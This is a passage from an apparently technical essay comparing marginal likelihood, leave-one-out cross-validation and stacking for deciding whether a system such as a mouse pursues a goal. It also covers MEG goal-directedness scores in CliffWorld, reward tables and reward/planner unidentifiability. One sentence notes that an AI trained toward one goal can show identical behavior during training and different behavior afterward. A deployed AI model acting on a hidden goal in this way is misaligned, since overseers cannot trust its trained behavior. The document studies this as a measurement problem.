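The theorem of Fong and Holmes, which links the marginal likelihood to cross-validation, follows from this sum. Imagine a table with one row for every possible order of the observations, and in column *i* the log score of the model's *i*-th prediction. Every row adds up to the log marginal likelihood, because the order doesn't affect the probability of the whole record. The predictions in column *i* use *i* − 1 observations, and the column covers every possible choice of those observations and of the next one. Its average is therefore the *leave-p-out* score with *p* = *n* − *i* + 1, for which the model learns from *n* − *p*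 observations and predicts the other *p*. If *S<sub>p</sub>* is the average log score per predicted observation, then

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid M) = \sum_{p=1}^{n} S_p , \qquad\text{whereas}\qquad \text{elpd}_{\text{loo}} = n\,S_1 .$$

The mouse went to the cheese in 80 of 100 choices, and the goal model has a uniform prior on reliability. The model's average log probability per choice is −0.69 with no data, −0.63 after one choice, −0.54 after ten and −0.51 after 99. The 100 such averages, from no data to 99 choices, add up to the log marginal likelihood of −52.3, while 100 times the last one is the leave-one-out score of −51.0. The goal model loses 2.3 nats by averaging over reliabilities, and about a third of that loss comes from predictions based on fewer than ten choices.

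The dispute is therefore about how much weight to give predictions made from little or no data. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms in the marginal likelihood come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data, and they think analysts may often not want to count those terms. But defenders of the marginal likelihood can cite their proof that, under fairly general conditions, only the logarithmic score gives one-step-ahead predictions the same total whatever the order of the observations.

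### A straight line and a vague prior

To show how much the early predictions can matter, Fong and Holmes drew 100 noisy points from a straight line with a slope of 0.5. They compared three models: a constant, a line and a quadratic curve. The slope and the curvature had normal priors centered on zero, and they varied the variance of these priors. They computed the marginal likelihood and a conditional marginal likelihood, which sets aside a random 10% of the data for training. They averaged the conditional score over many random splits and scaled it up to 100 points.

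| Model | Marginal likelihood, variance 1 | Marginal likelihood, variance 10,000 | After training, variance 1 | After training, variance 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −158.82 | −158.82 | −153.80 | −153.80 |
| Line (true) | −156.26 | −160.81 | −150.77 | −150.91 |
| Quadratic | −157.80 | −166.93 | −151.90 | −152.30 |

With a variance of 10,000, the marginal likelihood picks the constant, which is wrong. The score after training picks the line under either prior.

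A variance of 10,000 means a standard deviation of 100, so under this prior a slope of 50 is almost as plausible as the true slope of 0.5. The prior is 100 times as wide as the one with variance 1, which lowers the log marginal likelihood by about ln 100, or 4.6 nats, for each coefficient. The total drop is about 4.6 nats for the line and 9.2 for the quadratic. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* gives the same rule of thumb, that making a prior ten times wider divides the model's posterior probability by about ten if the prior is already nearly flat over the plausible values.

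Fong and Holmes found the same thing with real data when they tested whether a measure of family history helps to predict diabetes in a standard data set of 332 people. Under one prior, the marginal likelihood favored including family history by 1.1 nats. Under a prior with ten times the variance, that lead vanished, although the estimated effect of family history looked the same. Measured after a training phase, the lead was 1.5 nats under the first prior and 1.4 under the second.

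Training on part of the data before scoring removes most of the penalty for a vague prior, but the analyst has to choose how much data to train on. Under the vague prior, the line scores 1.4 nats higher than the needlessly complex quadratic after training on 10% of the data, 0.4 higher after 50% and 0.2 higher after 90%. A long training phase therefore removes most of the penalty for complexity along with the influence of the prior.

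### 5,100 trips out of 10,000

Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese on 5,100 of 10,000 trips. The observer compares chance with a goal model that gives equal prior weight to every reliability from 0 to 1. The Bayes factor is about 11 to 1 in favor of chance. Leave-one-out cross-validation favors the goal model by 1.0 nat, with a standard error of 2.0.

Both results start from the same best fit. With a reliability of 0.51, the goal model's log likelihood is 2.0 nats higher than that of chance. In leave-one-out, the goal model gives each held-out trip to the cheese a probability of 5,100/10,001 and each miss 4,900/10,001. These are lower than the best-fit probabilities by one part in 10,000, which lowers the total score by 1.0 nat over 10,000 predictions and leaves the goal model 1.0 nat ahead of chance. The marginal likelihood instead multiplies the best-fit likelihood by the Occam factor, which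 is the posterior's effective width (about 0.0125) divided by the prior's width (1). This subtracts 4.4 nats and puts the goal model 2.4 nats behind, so the marginal likelihood favors chance by a factor of e<sup>2.4</sup>, or about 11.

The leave-one-out penalty stays at about 1 nat however long the observer watches. Under the marginal likelihood, the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of choices, from 2.1 nats for 100 choices to 4.4 for 10,000 and 6.7 for a million. A conventional significance test would barely reject chance here, since a mouse choosing at random would land this far from 5,000 in either direction only about 5% of the time. Statisticians call this conflict between a significance test and a Bayes factor *Lindley's paradox*.

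#### How the prior on reliability changes the result

The uniform prior gives half its weight to mice that avoid the cheese. If the observer allows only reliabilities above one half, the prior weight on each remaining value doubles. About 98% of the posterior was already above one half, so the marginal likelihood almost doubles too, and the Bayes factor for chance drops from 10.8 to 5.5. Other priors change it much more:

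| Prior on the mouse's reliability | Bayes factor | Leave-one-out lead of the goal model |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax β from 0 to 1,000 | 5,500 to 1 for chance | 1.1 |
| Softmax β from 0 to 10 | 55 to 1 for chance | 1.1 |
| Reliability from 0 to 1 | 11 to 1 for chance | 1.0 |
| Reliability from 0.5 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 for chance | 1.1 |
| Reliability from 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.1 to 1 for chance | 1.1 |
| Reliability from 0.5 to 0.55 | 1.8 to 1 for the goal | 1.1 |
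| Reliability of exactly 0.51 | 7.4 to 1 for the goal | 2.0 |

Each prior is uniform over its range. Every row but the last leads to practically the same posterior, which gives a probability of about 95% that the reliability is between 0.50 and 0.52. The last row is the best that any goal model of this kind can do, but nobody could have chosen 0.51 before seeing the data.

The priors in the table express different hypotheses about the mouse. "It wants the cheese and usually gets it" implies a reliability of perhaps 0.7 or more, and even 0.7 makes this record 787 nats less probable than chance does. "It catches a faint smell of cheese now and then" implies a reliability barely above one half, which is consistent with the data. An observer who has one of these hypotheses in mind should use a prior that expresses it. The uniform prior from 0 to 1 expresses neither, so its result of 11 to one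 is hard to interpret. I would report several rows of the table instead of picking one.

#### Reading the standard error

Most of the conflict disappears once the observer considers the standard error. The goal model's leave-one-out lead is half a standard error, and far below the 4 nats under which Vehtari calls a difference small. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* describes software that converts the lead and its standard error into the probability that the lower-scoring model predicts worse. For the chance model, that probability would be about 0.69. Leave-one-out therefore only weakly favors the goal model, which doesn't contradict the Bayes factor.

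Even 0.69 is too precise. If the mouse chooses at random, a goal model with a fitted reliability of 0.51 will score about 2.0 nats below chance on the next 10,000 choices, although leave-one-out estimated a lead of 1.0. If the true reliability is 0.51, the model will score 2.0 nats above chance. The further a random mouse's past choices stray from an even split, the better the goal model fits them and the worse it predicts new ones.

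Sivula and colleagues found the same negative correlation in simulated regressions. The usual standard error does not account for it, because it is calculated only from the spread of the scores on individual observations. They also proved, for a simple regression, that the errors of leave-one-out remain strongly skewed even with unlimited data when one model contains the other and the extra effect is zero. More data will therefore not make a normal approximation accurate in that case.

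If an observer ignores the standard error and always picks the model with the higher score, leave-one-out produces more false alarms and the marginal likelihood misses more weak goals. With a uniform prior and 10,000 choices per record, leave-one-out picks the goal model for a random mouse in about 16% of records, compared with 0.3% for the marginal likelihood. For a mouse with a true reliability of 0.51, leave-one-out picks the goal model in about 72% of records, compared with 17% for the marginal likelihood. With 40,000 choices, the marginal likelihood detects this mouse's goal in about 79% of records, while leave-one-out's false alarm rate for a random mouse stays at about 16% no matter how much data are collected.

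### The limit on support for a simple law

Gronau and Wagenmakers objected to leave-one-out because it never strongly supports a simple law, even when the law is true. They convert the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_0 = \frac{\exp(\text{elpd}_0)}{\exp(\text{elpd}_0) + \exp(\text{elpd}_1)} .$$

Here model 0 is the simple law and model 1 a more flexible rival. Their proof is easy to follow for a mouse that has gone to the cheese on all *n* of its trips. The law "it always goes to the cheese" gives each trip a probability of 1 and so scores 0. The rival has a uniform prior on reliability, and after seeing the other *n* − 1 trips it gives the held-out trip a probability of *n*/(*n* + 1). Its total is

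$$n \ln\frac{n}{n+1} \;\to\; -1 .$$

As the number of successful trips grows, the rival predicts each one more accurately, but it also makes more predictions that fall slightly short. These effects cancel, so the law's lead approaches 1 nat and its weight approaches e/(1 + e), or about 0.731.

For this kind of law, the limit depends on the rival's prior. If that prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, the law's lead approaches *b*. Under a common prior with *b* = ½, the law's weight falls toward 0.62 as successes accumulate, so each further success slightly lowers the law's support even though it confirms the law.

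Their second example is a fair coin, which is the noise model for the mouse. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese in exactly half of 100 trips. If the observer holds out a success, 49 successes and 50 misses remain, so the goal model gives the held-out success a probability of 50/101. It gives a held-out miss the same probability. Because this is slightly below one half for every trip, the goal model's total log score ends up about 1 nat below the noise model's. As more balanced trips are added, the gap approaches 1 nat for every beta prior. With a uniform prior, the odds in favor of the noise model therefore never exceed about 2.7 to one, whereas the Bayes factor in its favor keeps growing. Gronau and Wagenmakers note that the statistician Harold Jeffreys described evidence this weak as "not worth more than a bare comment".

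They suggest penalizing models for access to the training data, with a larger penalty for models that benefit more from it. Another remedy, which goes back to the statistician Jun Shao, is to train on a smaller share of the data as the data set grows. Shao showed that this can make cross-validation select the true model in the long run. It also makes cross-validation more like the marginal likelihood, because more of the score comes from predictions based on relatively few observations.

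### The reply

Vehtari, Simpson, Yao and Gelman answered that the limit is well known and mostly harmless. The goal model with unknown reliability includes the noise model as the case where the reliability is one half. If the mouse chooses at random, the estimated reliability approaches one half and the two models' predictions converge. They see little difference between reporting that chance describes the data best and reporting that the flexible model does, with a reliability of about one half. They would usually keep the flexible model because it allows for uncertainty about the reliability.

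In his first response, the blog post *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Vehtari found the weight of 0.731 surprisingly high, since one would expect weights near 0.5 for two models that make practically the same predictions. He suspected that the idealized data were partly responsible, and in the mouse example they are. A mouse that really chooses at random rarely gets the cheese on exactly half its trips. Averaged over the records such a mouse would produce, the chance model leads by about half a nat, which corresponds to a weight of 0.62.

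In their reply, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues also complained that Gronau and Wagenmakers had ignored the standard error. But in the coin example, each held-out choice has the same probability under the goal model, so the estimated standard error is zero and including it changes nothing. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge this, but regard it as a sign of how strange the data are, since cross-validation treats the observed data as representative of future data, and future choices will not split exactly evenly.

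Vehtari and coauthors proposed a more informative experiment, in which the simple law is slightly false. If the mouse's true reliability is ½ + ε, the posterior becomes narrower than ε after roughly 1/ε² choices, but leave-one-out needs far more choices before it clearly favors the goal model. Suppose ε = 0.01, and the mouse goes to the cheese on 5,100 of its first 10,000 trips. Its estimated reliability is then two posterior standard deviations above one half. If it keeps going to the cheese 51% of the time, leave-one-out needs about 50,000 choices before the goal model's lead is twice its standard error. By then the Bayes factor also favors the goal model, by about 120 to one. Vehtari and coauthors explain that leave-one-out needs the extra data because it doesn't assume that any of the models describes future data.

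#### Stacking

They also recommend a different way of computing weights. *Stacking* combines the forecasts of several models and looks for the weights that make the combined forecast best on held-out data:

$$\max_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1 .$$

Suppose we have two fixed models of the mouse that went to the cheese 80 times in 100. One is a cheese-seeker that goes to the cheese with probability 0.95, and the other is chance, with probability 0.5. The Bayes factor favors the seeker by 200 to one, so with equal prior odds its posterior probability is 0.995. Stacking gives the seeker a weight of two thirds and chance one third, because that mixture predicts a trip to the cheese with probability 0.8, the observed rate. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* contrasts stacking with *Bayesian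 model averaging*, which weights forecasts by the models' posterior probabilities.

For the mouse that never misses, stacking gives the law "it always goes to the cheese" a weight of 1. The law predicts each held-out trip better than its rival does, so mixing in any of the rival's forecast makes the prediction worse. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues present this as an answer to the complaint about limited support, but concede that a weight that doesn't depend on the number of trips may look suspicious. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* advises against trusting stacking when every observation is a success, since such data contain almost no information about how often failures occur.

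### The rejoinder

Gronau and Wagenmakers replied that two white swans would then be enough to give "all swans are white" a weight of 1. They also constructed a case in which stacking rules out the most plausible model. The same problem arises for a mouse that got the cheese 10 times in 20, if three models divide up the possible reliabilities: an avoider (below 0.25), a roughly random mouse (0.25 to 0.75) and a seeker (above 0.75). With a uniform prior over all reliabilities, the random mouse has a posterior probability of 0.99. Stacking gives it a weight of 0 and gives the avoider and the seeker half the weight each.

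The reason is again the slight lean that comes from holding out a choice. The model of the random mouse gives each held-out choice a probability of only 0.479. The avoider and the seeker give it 0.776 and 0.221, or the other way around, so an equal mixture always gives 0.498. The mixture is fine as a forecast, but it would be absurd to conclude that half of the evidence points to avoidance and half to seeking. Stacking's developers don't claim that the weights are probabilities that the models are true, so this example refutes only a misuse of stacking. But observers who want to know whether the mouse has a goal might misuse it in just this way.

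The same example supports a more general objection. Bayes' rule gives the same forecasts whether the observer treats the three ranges as separate models or as parts of one model with an unknown reliability. Stacking forecasts can differ between the two descriptions, because stacking uses Bayes' rule within each model but a different method to combine models. Gronau and Wagenmakers conclude that anyone who refuses to give probabilities to models because none is exactly true should also refuse to give them to parameter values. This is a good point about consistency, but it doesn't remove the practical problem that posterior probabilities, of models or of parameter values, can become extreme when all the candidates are wrong.

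The rejoinder also discusses a proposal by the psychologists Shiffrin and Chandramouli to compare only models that don't overlap, such as "the reliability is within 0.01 of one half" and "it is further away". Leave-one-out then selects the correct model in the long run. Gronau and Wagenmakers accept this but argue that an exact value can sometimes be true. For example, if people guess which side of a screen the next picture will appear on, and the experimenter has shuffled equal numbers of left and right pictures, their chance of being correct without extrasensory perception is exactly one half. The same holds for a mouse that can't sense the cheese, provided the experimenter places the cheese at random. Without randomization, even a slight preference for one side could move the rate away from one half.

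### Whether either score answers the scientific question

Navarro, in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, doubts that we can learn much about real research from such examples and offers one in which the Bayes factor gives a poor answer. If the mouse goes to the cheese on every trip but one, the law "it always goes to the cheese" gives this record a probability of zero. The Bayes factor therefore rules out the law in favor of a model in which every reliability is equally plausible. Navarro thinks any sensible scientist would still say the law is closer to the truth.

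Gronau and Wagenmakers answer that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", and that people who want to keep the law actually believe "almost all swans are white", which they should add as a third model. The law would also fail under leave-one-out, because it gives the exception a probability of zero when that observation is held out. Navarro calls the example silly and uses it to argue instead that a score can depend mainly on an auxiliary assumption nobody cares about, such as the absence of errors.

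Navarro's main argument is that a good theory should correctly predict new phenomena. Psychologists value the Rescorla–Wagner model, a 1972 theory of how animals learn to associate events, mainly because it did so. They would have been much less impressed if it had only predicted more data from the old experiments. Navarro doubts that any statistical method can estimate how a model will perform in experiments that nobody has designed yet.

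Lee and Navarro asked people to rate the similarity of nine items that combined three shapes with three colors. The best statistical criterion they knew of selected a representation with four dimensions. That representation failed badly when they used it to model how people sorted the same items into categories. People paid attention to features such as "circle or not a circle", which were not separate dimensions in the representation, and the sorting task required six dimensions. The four-dimensional representation described the ratings well, so a better score on the ratings would not have revealed the problem.

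In another study, Navarro and colleagues listed the qualitative patterns that any theory of the data had to explain, such as one curve crossing another, and checked whether their model produced them under most parameter values. They largely ignored how closely the model fitted the numbers. The test with the moved cheese is a simple version of this. The goal model predicts a change of direction at any reliability above one half, so the observer can check for the change without a prior on reliability. Vehtari cites Navarro with approval and says that cross-validation should complement an understanding of such patterns, not replace it.

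Gronau and Wagenmakers agree that theory should come first, but point out that a pattern that looks obvious to an enthusiast may look like random error to a skeptic. A calculation helps settle which it is. A mouse that follows the cheese 51% of the time shows no visible pattern, so an observer who cares about an effect that small needs statistics.

### Concluding that there is no goal

Comparing leave-one-out scores for chance and for a goal model of unknown reliability can't establish that the mouse doesn't seek the cheese, because the comparison never favors chance by more than about 2.7 to one, however many choices the observer records. The Bayes factor can provide strong evidence for chance, but its size depends on the prior, and the table for the 5,100 trips shows how much.

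The limit exists because the goal model can turn into the noise model. It disappears if the observer specifies in advance how reliably a cheese-seeking mouse must reach the cheese. Suppose the observer requires a reliability of at least 0.6, and the mouse gets the cheese in 500 of 1,000 trips. The noise model then leads by more than 20 nats on either score, and the lead keeps growing with further trips. For leave-one-out, the lead is more than three times its standard error. This is evidence against a reliability of 0.6 or more, but not against every goal, since the mouse might still go to the cheese 52% of the time, although most people who say that a mouse wants cheese mean something stronger than that.

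One can instead estimate the reliability and report the range. After 50 trips to the cheese in 100, the reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. After 5,000 trips in 10,000, it is between 0.49 and 0.51, so any desire for the cheese has almost no effect on where the mouse goes. Both sides of the dispute can accept that conclusion, but it applies only to the cheese. A mouse that always goes left to reach its nest would produce the same record if the cheese was on the left half the time.

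## What happens when the reward model can fit almost anything

An observer who finds that a mouse doesn't care about cheese can go on to try other rewards, such as its nest or the warmth of one wall. If the class of rewards is wide enough, this search always succeeds. Take any deterministic policy π, which has one fixed action for each state, and define

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(s)=a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

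A system that follows π collects a reward of 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can collect, so π is optimal for this reward whatever π is. If the system is a mouse that runs in circles, it gets a reward for each turn. The reward function only restates the policy, so "the mouse pursues *R*<sub>π</sub>" makes the same predictions as a device model with the same list of reactions. Policies with some randomness are no harder to fit, by the theorem of Cao and colleagues.

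### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The measure that gave the mouse 0.19 nats per choice is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a given reward function, MacDermott and colleagues consider every average reward that some policy could earn. For each of these amounts they pick the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, so that the model assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. In the decision problems discussed here, the resulting policies are the softmax policies, one for each value of β. The score is the log score of the softmax policy that predicts the system best, minus the log score of chance:

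$$\mathrm{MEG}_R(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \Big(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\right]$$

Here |*A*| is the number of actions, and the expectation is over the system's actual behavior. The best β is easy to find by raising β when the system earns more reward than the model predicts and lowering it when the system earns less.

Fitting β makes the units of reward irrelevant. With β fixed at 1, a mouse that always gets the cheese would have a log score of −0.13 if the rewards were +1 and −1, but −0.018 if they were +2 and −2. β can also be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that gets it 80% of the time. A system scores 0 for any reward that its actions can't affect, so Dennett's lectern scores 0.

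When the observer doesn't know the reward, the score becomes the highest MEG of any reward function in a chosen class. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and earns 10 for reaching the top right. A cliff along the top row costs 10, all other squares cost 1, and wind pushes the system an extra square upward 30% of the time. For the version with an unknown reward, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units assigned a reward to each square, and the experimenters adjusted the network until the softmax policy predicted the system as well as possible. In some runs they enlarged the goal to several squares, and in others they made the system move at random part of the time. The scores are totals for a whole run, in nats:

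| Policy | Score with the true reward | Score with the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Best policy, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Best policy, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Best policy, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random moves 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random moves 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random moves 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |

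In the first row, the search did worse than the true reward, although the network could have represented that reward. MacDermott and colleagues note that the search can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound.

In the next three rows, the search selects a different goal from the one the policy was made for. The best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicts it better than the true reward, which also covers the other goal squares. Blocking the nearest squares could distinguish the two goals, because only a system with the wider goal would go on to the others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses the same problem in AI training, where two goals can produce identical behavior during training and different behavior afterwards.

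The gap is widest for the system that moves at random 10% of the time, whose score rises from 2.4 to 26.1 when the observer may choose the reward. This is probably partly because the softmax rule gives low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward. A random step over the cliff is such a mistake, so fitting it under the true reward requires a lower β, which makes the model worse at predicting the good moves too. A different reward can penalize the cliff less, but then the search has fitted the system's mistakes along with its goal.

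MEG takes its maximum on the behavior it is meant to explain, without an Occam factor or held-out data. Fitting β this way is harmless if the observer knows the policy exactly, but that knowledge doesn't help distinguish a reward that explains the policy from one that memorizes it.

### Leaving actions out of the reward

MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the class of rewards is expressive enough, every deterministic policy is as goal-directed as possible toward its own actions. To prevent this, they let the reward depend only on variables other than the actions, such as the squares in CliffWorld. They mention penalizing complicated rewards as an alternative.

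The safeguard removes a lot of freedom. In a grid with 100 squares and four moves, a policy has 300 free numbers, while a reward for squares has only 100, so most policies have no exact fit. The safeguard works less well if the state records what the system has done. If each state can be reached by only one sequence of actions, a reward for states is also a reward for actions, and it can fit any deterministic policy. Text has this property because the text so far contains every word a language model has chosen. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own output would not be very insightful.

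Leaving out too much causes the opposite error. If the mouse cares about warmth and the observer records only squares and cheese, the mouse's score may be misleadingly low. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, the score only shows how well a formal model fits a system, and an observer can describe goals at any level of detail. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin or within a certain time. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only the protein in it. The CliffWorld results support them in part, because the score depends on whether the goal is one square or four. But many of these descriptions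 predict different behavior in some situations. An experimenter can replace the cheese with pure protein and see whether the mouse still comes. The observer is free to choose only between descriptions that make the same predictions under every possible change.

MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that MEG can change with the situations a system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. The researchers suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from goals that merely fit one set of situations, but they leave this to future work.

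### A reward table in a small maze

A *reward table* has a separate entry for every action in every state. We can see how the two standards treat such a table using a maze of 25 squares, with cheese on one square and a single shortest route to it from each of the others. An experimenter puts a mouse on each of the 24 squares without cheese ten times and records its first move (up, down, left or right), for a total of 240 moves. From each square, the mouse makes the move toward the cheese eight times and two different wrong moves once each.

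A second, clockwork mouse has a favorite move for each square, which its maker picked at random. Like the first mouse, it makes its favorite move eight times out of ten. The other two times, it slips and makes two different moves. Its favorite move leads toward the cheese in only six squares. Including slips that happen to go that way, it moves toward the cheese 60 times out of 240, exactly the rate expected by chance.

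The cheese reward uses the error-rate rule with a uniform prior on reliability. The reward table can produce any policy, so its prior gives equal weight to every set of move probabilities in each square. The log scores are:

| Mouse and model | Best fit | Marginal likelihood | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-seeking mouse, cheese reward | −172.8 | −175.6 | −173.8 |
| Cheese-seeking mouse, reward table | −153.4 | −243.7 | −216.3 |
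| Clockwork mouse, cheese reward | −332.7 | −335.4 | −333.7 |
| Clockwork mouse, reward table | −153.4 | −243.7 | −216.3 |
| Either mouse, chance | −332.7 | −332.7 | −332.7 |

For the cheese-seeking mouse, an observer who looks only at the best fit will prefer the table, because it can also match the two particular slips in each square. Both standards favor the cheese reward instead, by 68 nats on marginal likelihood and by more than 40 on leave-one-out. As with the single corridor, only the penalty in the marginal likelihood keeps growing with more data. The table has 71 more adjustable numbers than the cheese reward, so if the mouse's mistakes really are evenly spread, each tenfold increase in the data adds about 82 nats to the cheese reward's lead on marginal likelihood. On leave-one-out, the lead settles at around 36 nats. After 24,000 moves, that is less than 0.002 nats per move, so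 the table predicts further moves in this maze almost as well as the cheese reward does.

For the clockwork mouse, the table beats chance by a wide margin on both standards (89 and 116 nats), as it should, because the mouse doesn't move at random. But an observer who counted the table as a goal model would conclude that the mouse has a goal. Neither standard can prevent this mistake, because the table is equivalent to the device model that Orseau and colleagues use. Both predict the next move with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 4), so they give every record the same probability and no score can separate them.

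When the observer holds out single moves, the table can predict them well on any square the mouse has visited often enough. If the observer holds out whole squares instead, the table has no data about the square it has to predict, so it scores −332.7, the same as chance. The cheese reward still scores about −173 for the cheese-seeking mouse.

Next, the experimenter moves some walls, which changes the shortest route from ten of the squares. The cheese-seeking mouse now makes the new best move there eight times out of ten. Suppose it had made that move once in each of these squares before, and that its two slips are one return to the old favorite and one other move it had also made once. With all estimates frozen, the 100 moves from these squares give

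$$\begin{aligned} \text{cheese reward:}\quad & -72.0\\ \text{chance:}\quad & -138.6\\ \text{memorized moves:}\quad & -179.6 \end{aligned}$$

so the memorized table does 41 nats worse than chance. The clockwork mouse would keep its old favorites, even where they now lead into a wall, and the memorized table would go on predicting it well. That success would be no evidence for a goal, because a list of habits predicts the same thing.

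Other reward tables would have passed the test, such as one that gives the mouse a negative reward for every step until it reaches the cheese. That table fits behavior in the old maze about as well as the memorized one does, and it predicts the new moves correctly. The class of reward tables therefore contains both the right goal and the list of habits, and behavior in the old maze isn't enough to choose between them.

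A reward fitted in one environment can work poorly in others. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) fitted reward tables to simulated experts in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every method used 100 demonstrations. They then computed the best policy for each learned reward in 1,000 new environments and recorded the largest loss. When the training environments were all quite different from each other, the loss (multiplied by 100) was 18.18 for a reward fitted in one environment, which was worse than the 15.05 for a policy copied directly from the expert. Spreading the demonstrations evenly over ten environments reduced the loss to 3.15, and choosing environments for how much they would reveal reduced it to 2.86, so most of the gain came from using several environments. The choice mattered more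 in a less regular set of environments, where the loss was 19.59 for the even spread and 12.63 for the chosen environments.

In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, the method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated experts follow the softmax rule, so they wander evenly when they can't reach a goal. A memorized reward fails to predict this even wandering, which shows that the experts don't prefer any of the ordinary squares or moves for their own sake. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise found that rewards carried over better to new environments when an algorithm selected environments that exposed different parts of the reward.

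### Tuning the prior on the data

The marginal likelihood penalizes the reward table only as far as its prior spreads probability over behavior that didn't occur. An observer can shrink the penalty by choosing the prior after seeing the moves:

| Prior over reward tables | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|
| Every set of move probabilities equally likely | −243.7 |
| One favorite move per square, all 4<sup>24</sup> choices equally likely | −208.8 |
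| The favorite moves that the mouse turned out to have | −175.6 |
| The exact move frequencies that the observer counted | −153.4 |

The first two priors don't depend on the data. An observer might reasonably hold the second before the experiment, expecting the mouse to have a favorite move in each square and to be equally reliable everywhere. The third uses one of the 4<sup>24</sup> (280 trillion) possible sets of favorites, chosen after seeing the data, which avoids a penalty of 24 ln 4, or 33.3 nats. It scores the same as the cheese reward for the cheese-seeking mouse and 157 nats above chance for the clockwork mouse. The fourth prior leaves nothing to average over, so the marginal likelihood is just the best fit.

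Lotfi and colleagues give the extreme example of a model whose prior puts all its probability on the observed data set. No model can have a higher marginal likelihood, yet this one is useless for any other data. So choosing models by marginal likelihood can also lead to overfitting, even though its defenders recommend it as protection against that.

Statisticians nevertheless deliberately tune priors, a practice called *empirical Bayes*, which works well when there is little to tune. According to Lotfi and colleagues, it is the standard way to set the few adjustable features of a Gaussian process, a flexible model for curves, and gives much better results than ordinary cross-validation. In the maze, the observer could tune one number, shared by all squares, that sets how consistent the mouse's habits are likely to be. That would raise the first score in the table by only 6 nats, to −237.9,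 and leave the cheese reward far ahead. But the method doesn't limit how much of the prior can be tuned. Lotfi and colleagues also mention variational autoencoders, networks whose designers treat an entire decoder, often with millions of parameters, as a setting of the prior and tune it in a similar way.

When someone reports a marginal likelihood for a goal model, it therefore helps to ask how many features of the prior the researcher fixed beforehand. A researcher who tuned the prior can restore the penalty by averaging over the tuned settings under a further prior. Testing the model on new moves also helps, but if they come from the same maze, a tuned table will pass as easily as before.

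### Splitting behavior into a reward and a planner

So far, the observer has assumed a fixed theory of the mistakes the system makes in pursuing its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe a system by a reward *R* and a *planner* *p*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the system's skill, bias and stupidity. The observer sees only the policy π = *p*(*R*) and wants to recover both *R* and *p*.

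Their first theorem is that, for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner may ignore the reward and always return the same policy. So behavior alone doesn't rule out any reward. Someone who picks one of the compatible rewards and maximizes it on the system's behalf may cause at least half the worst possible loss, as measured by the system's real reward.

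Results of this kind usually disappear once the observer prefers simple explanations. Here the preference for simplicity doesn't help, because several silly pairs are extremely simple:

- A planner that ignores rewards and always returns π, together with a reward of zero everywhere.
- A planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, together with the memorized reward *R*<sub>π</sub>.
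- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with −*R*<sub>π</sub>.

Each of these takes only a few more lines of code than π. A short program can compute π from any compatible pair, including the right one, by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than π, and the silly pairs are within a small constant of the shortest possible description. This assumes a reasonable programming language.

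Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that, for people, the right pair takes longer to describe than the silly ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's behavior includes these prices but not which part of each is bias. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to the next. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about length as a conjecture, supported by such examples and by the failure of everyone who has looked for a simple rule. It is less convincing for a mouse in a corridor, where "wants cheese, reliability 0.8" is about as short as any other description.

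Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't fix the argument either. If the measure also counts running time, the planner that ignores rewards still counts as simple, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. Some people have proposed requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the three pairs above, but a combination that uses the first pair for half of the states and the second for the rest can still meet the requirement.

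#### Which pairs new environments can separate

In the old maze, all the pairs agree with the behavior of a mouse that always moves toward the cheese. After the experimenter moves the walls, some of them make different predictions:

| Explanation fitted in the old maze | Prediction after the walls move |
|---|---|
| Wants cheese and plans well | Takes the new route |
| Wants nothing and always makes these moves | Repeats the old moves |
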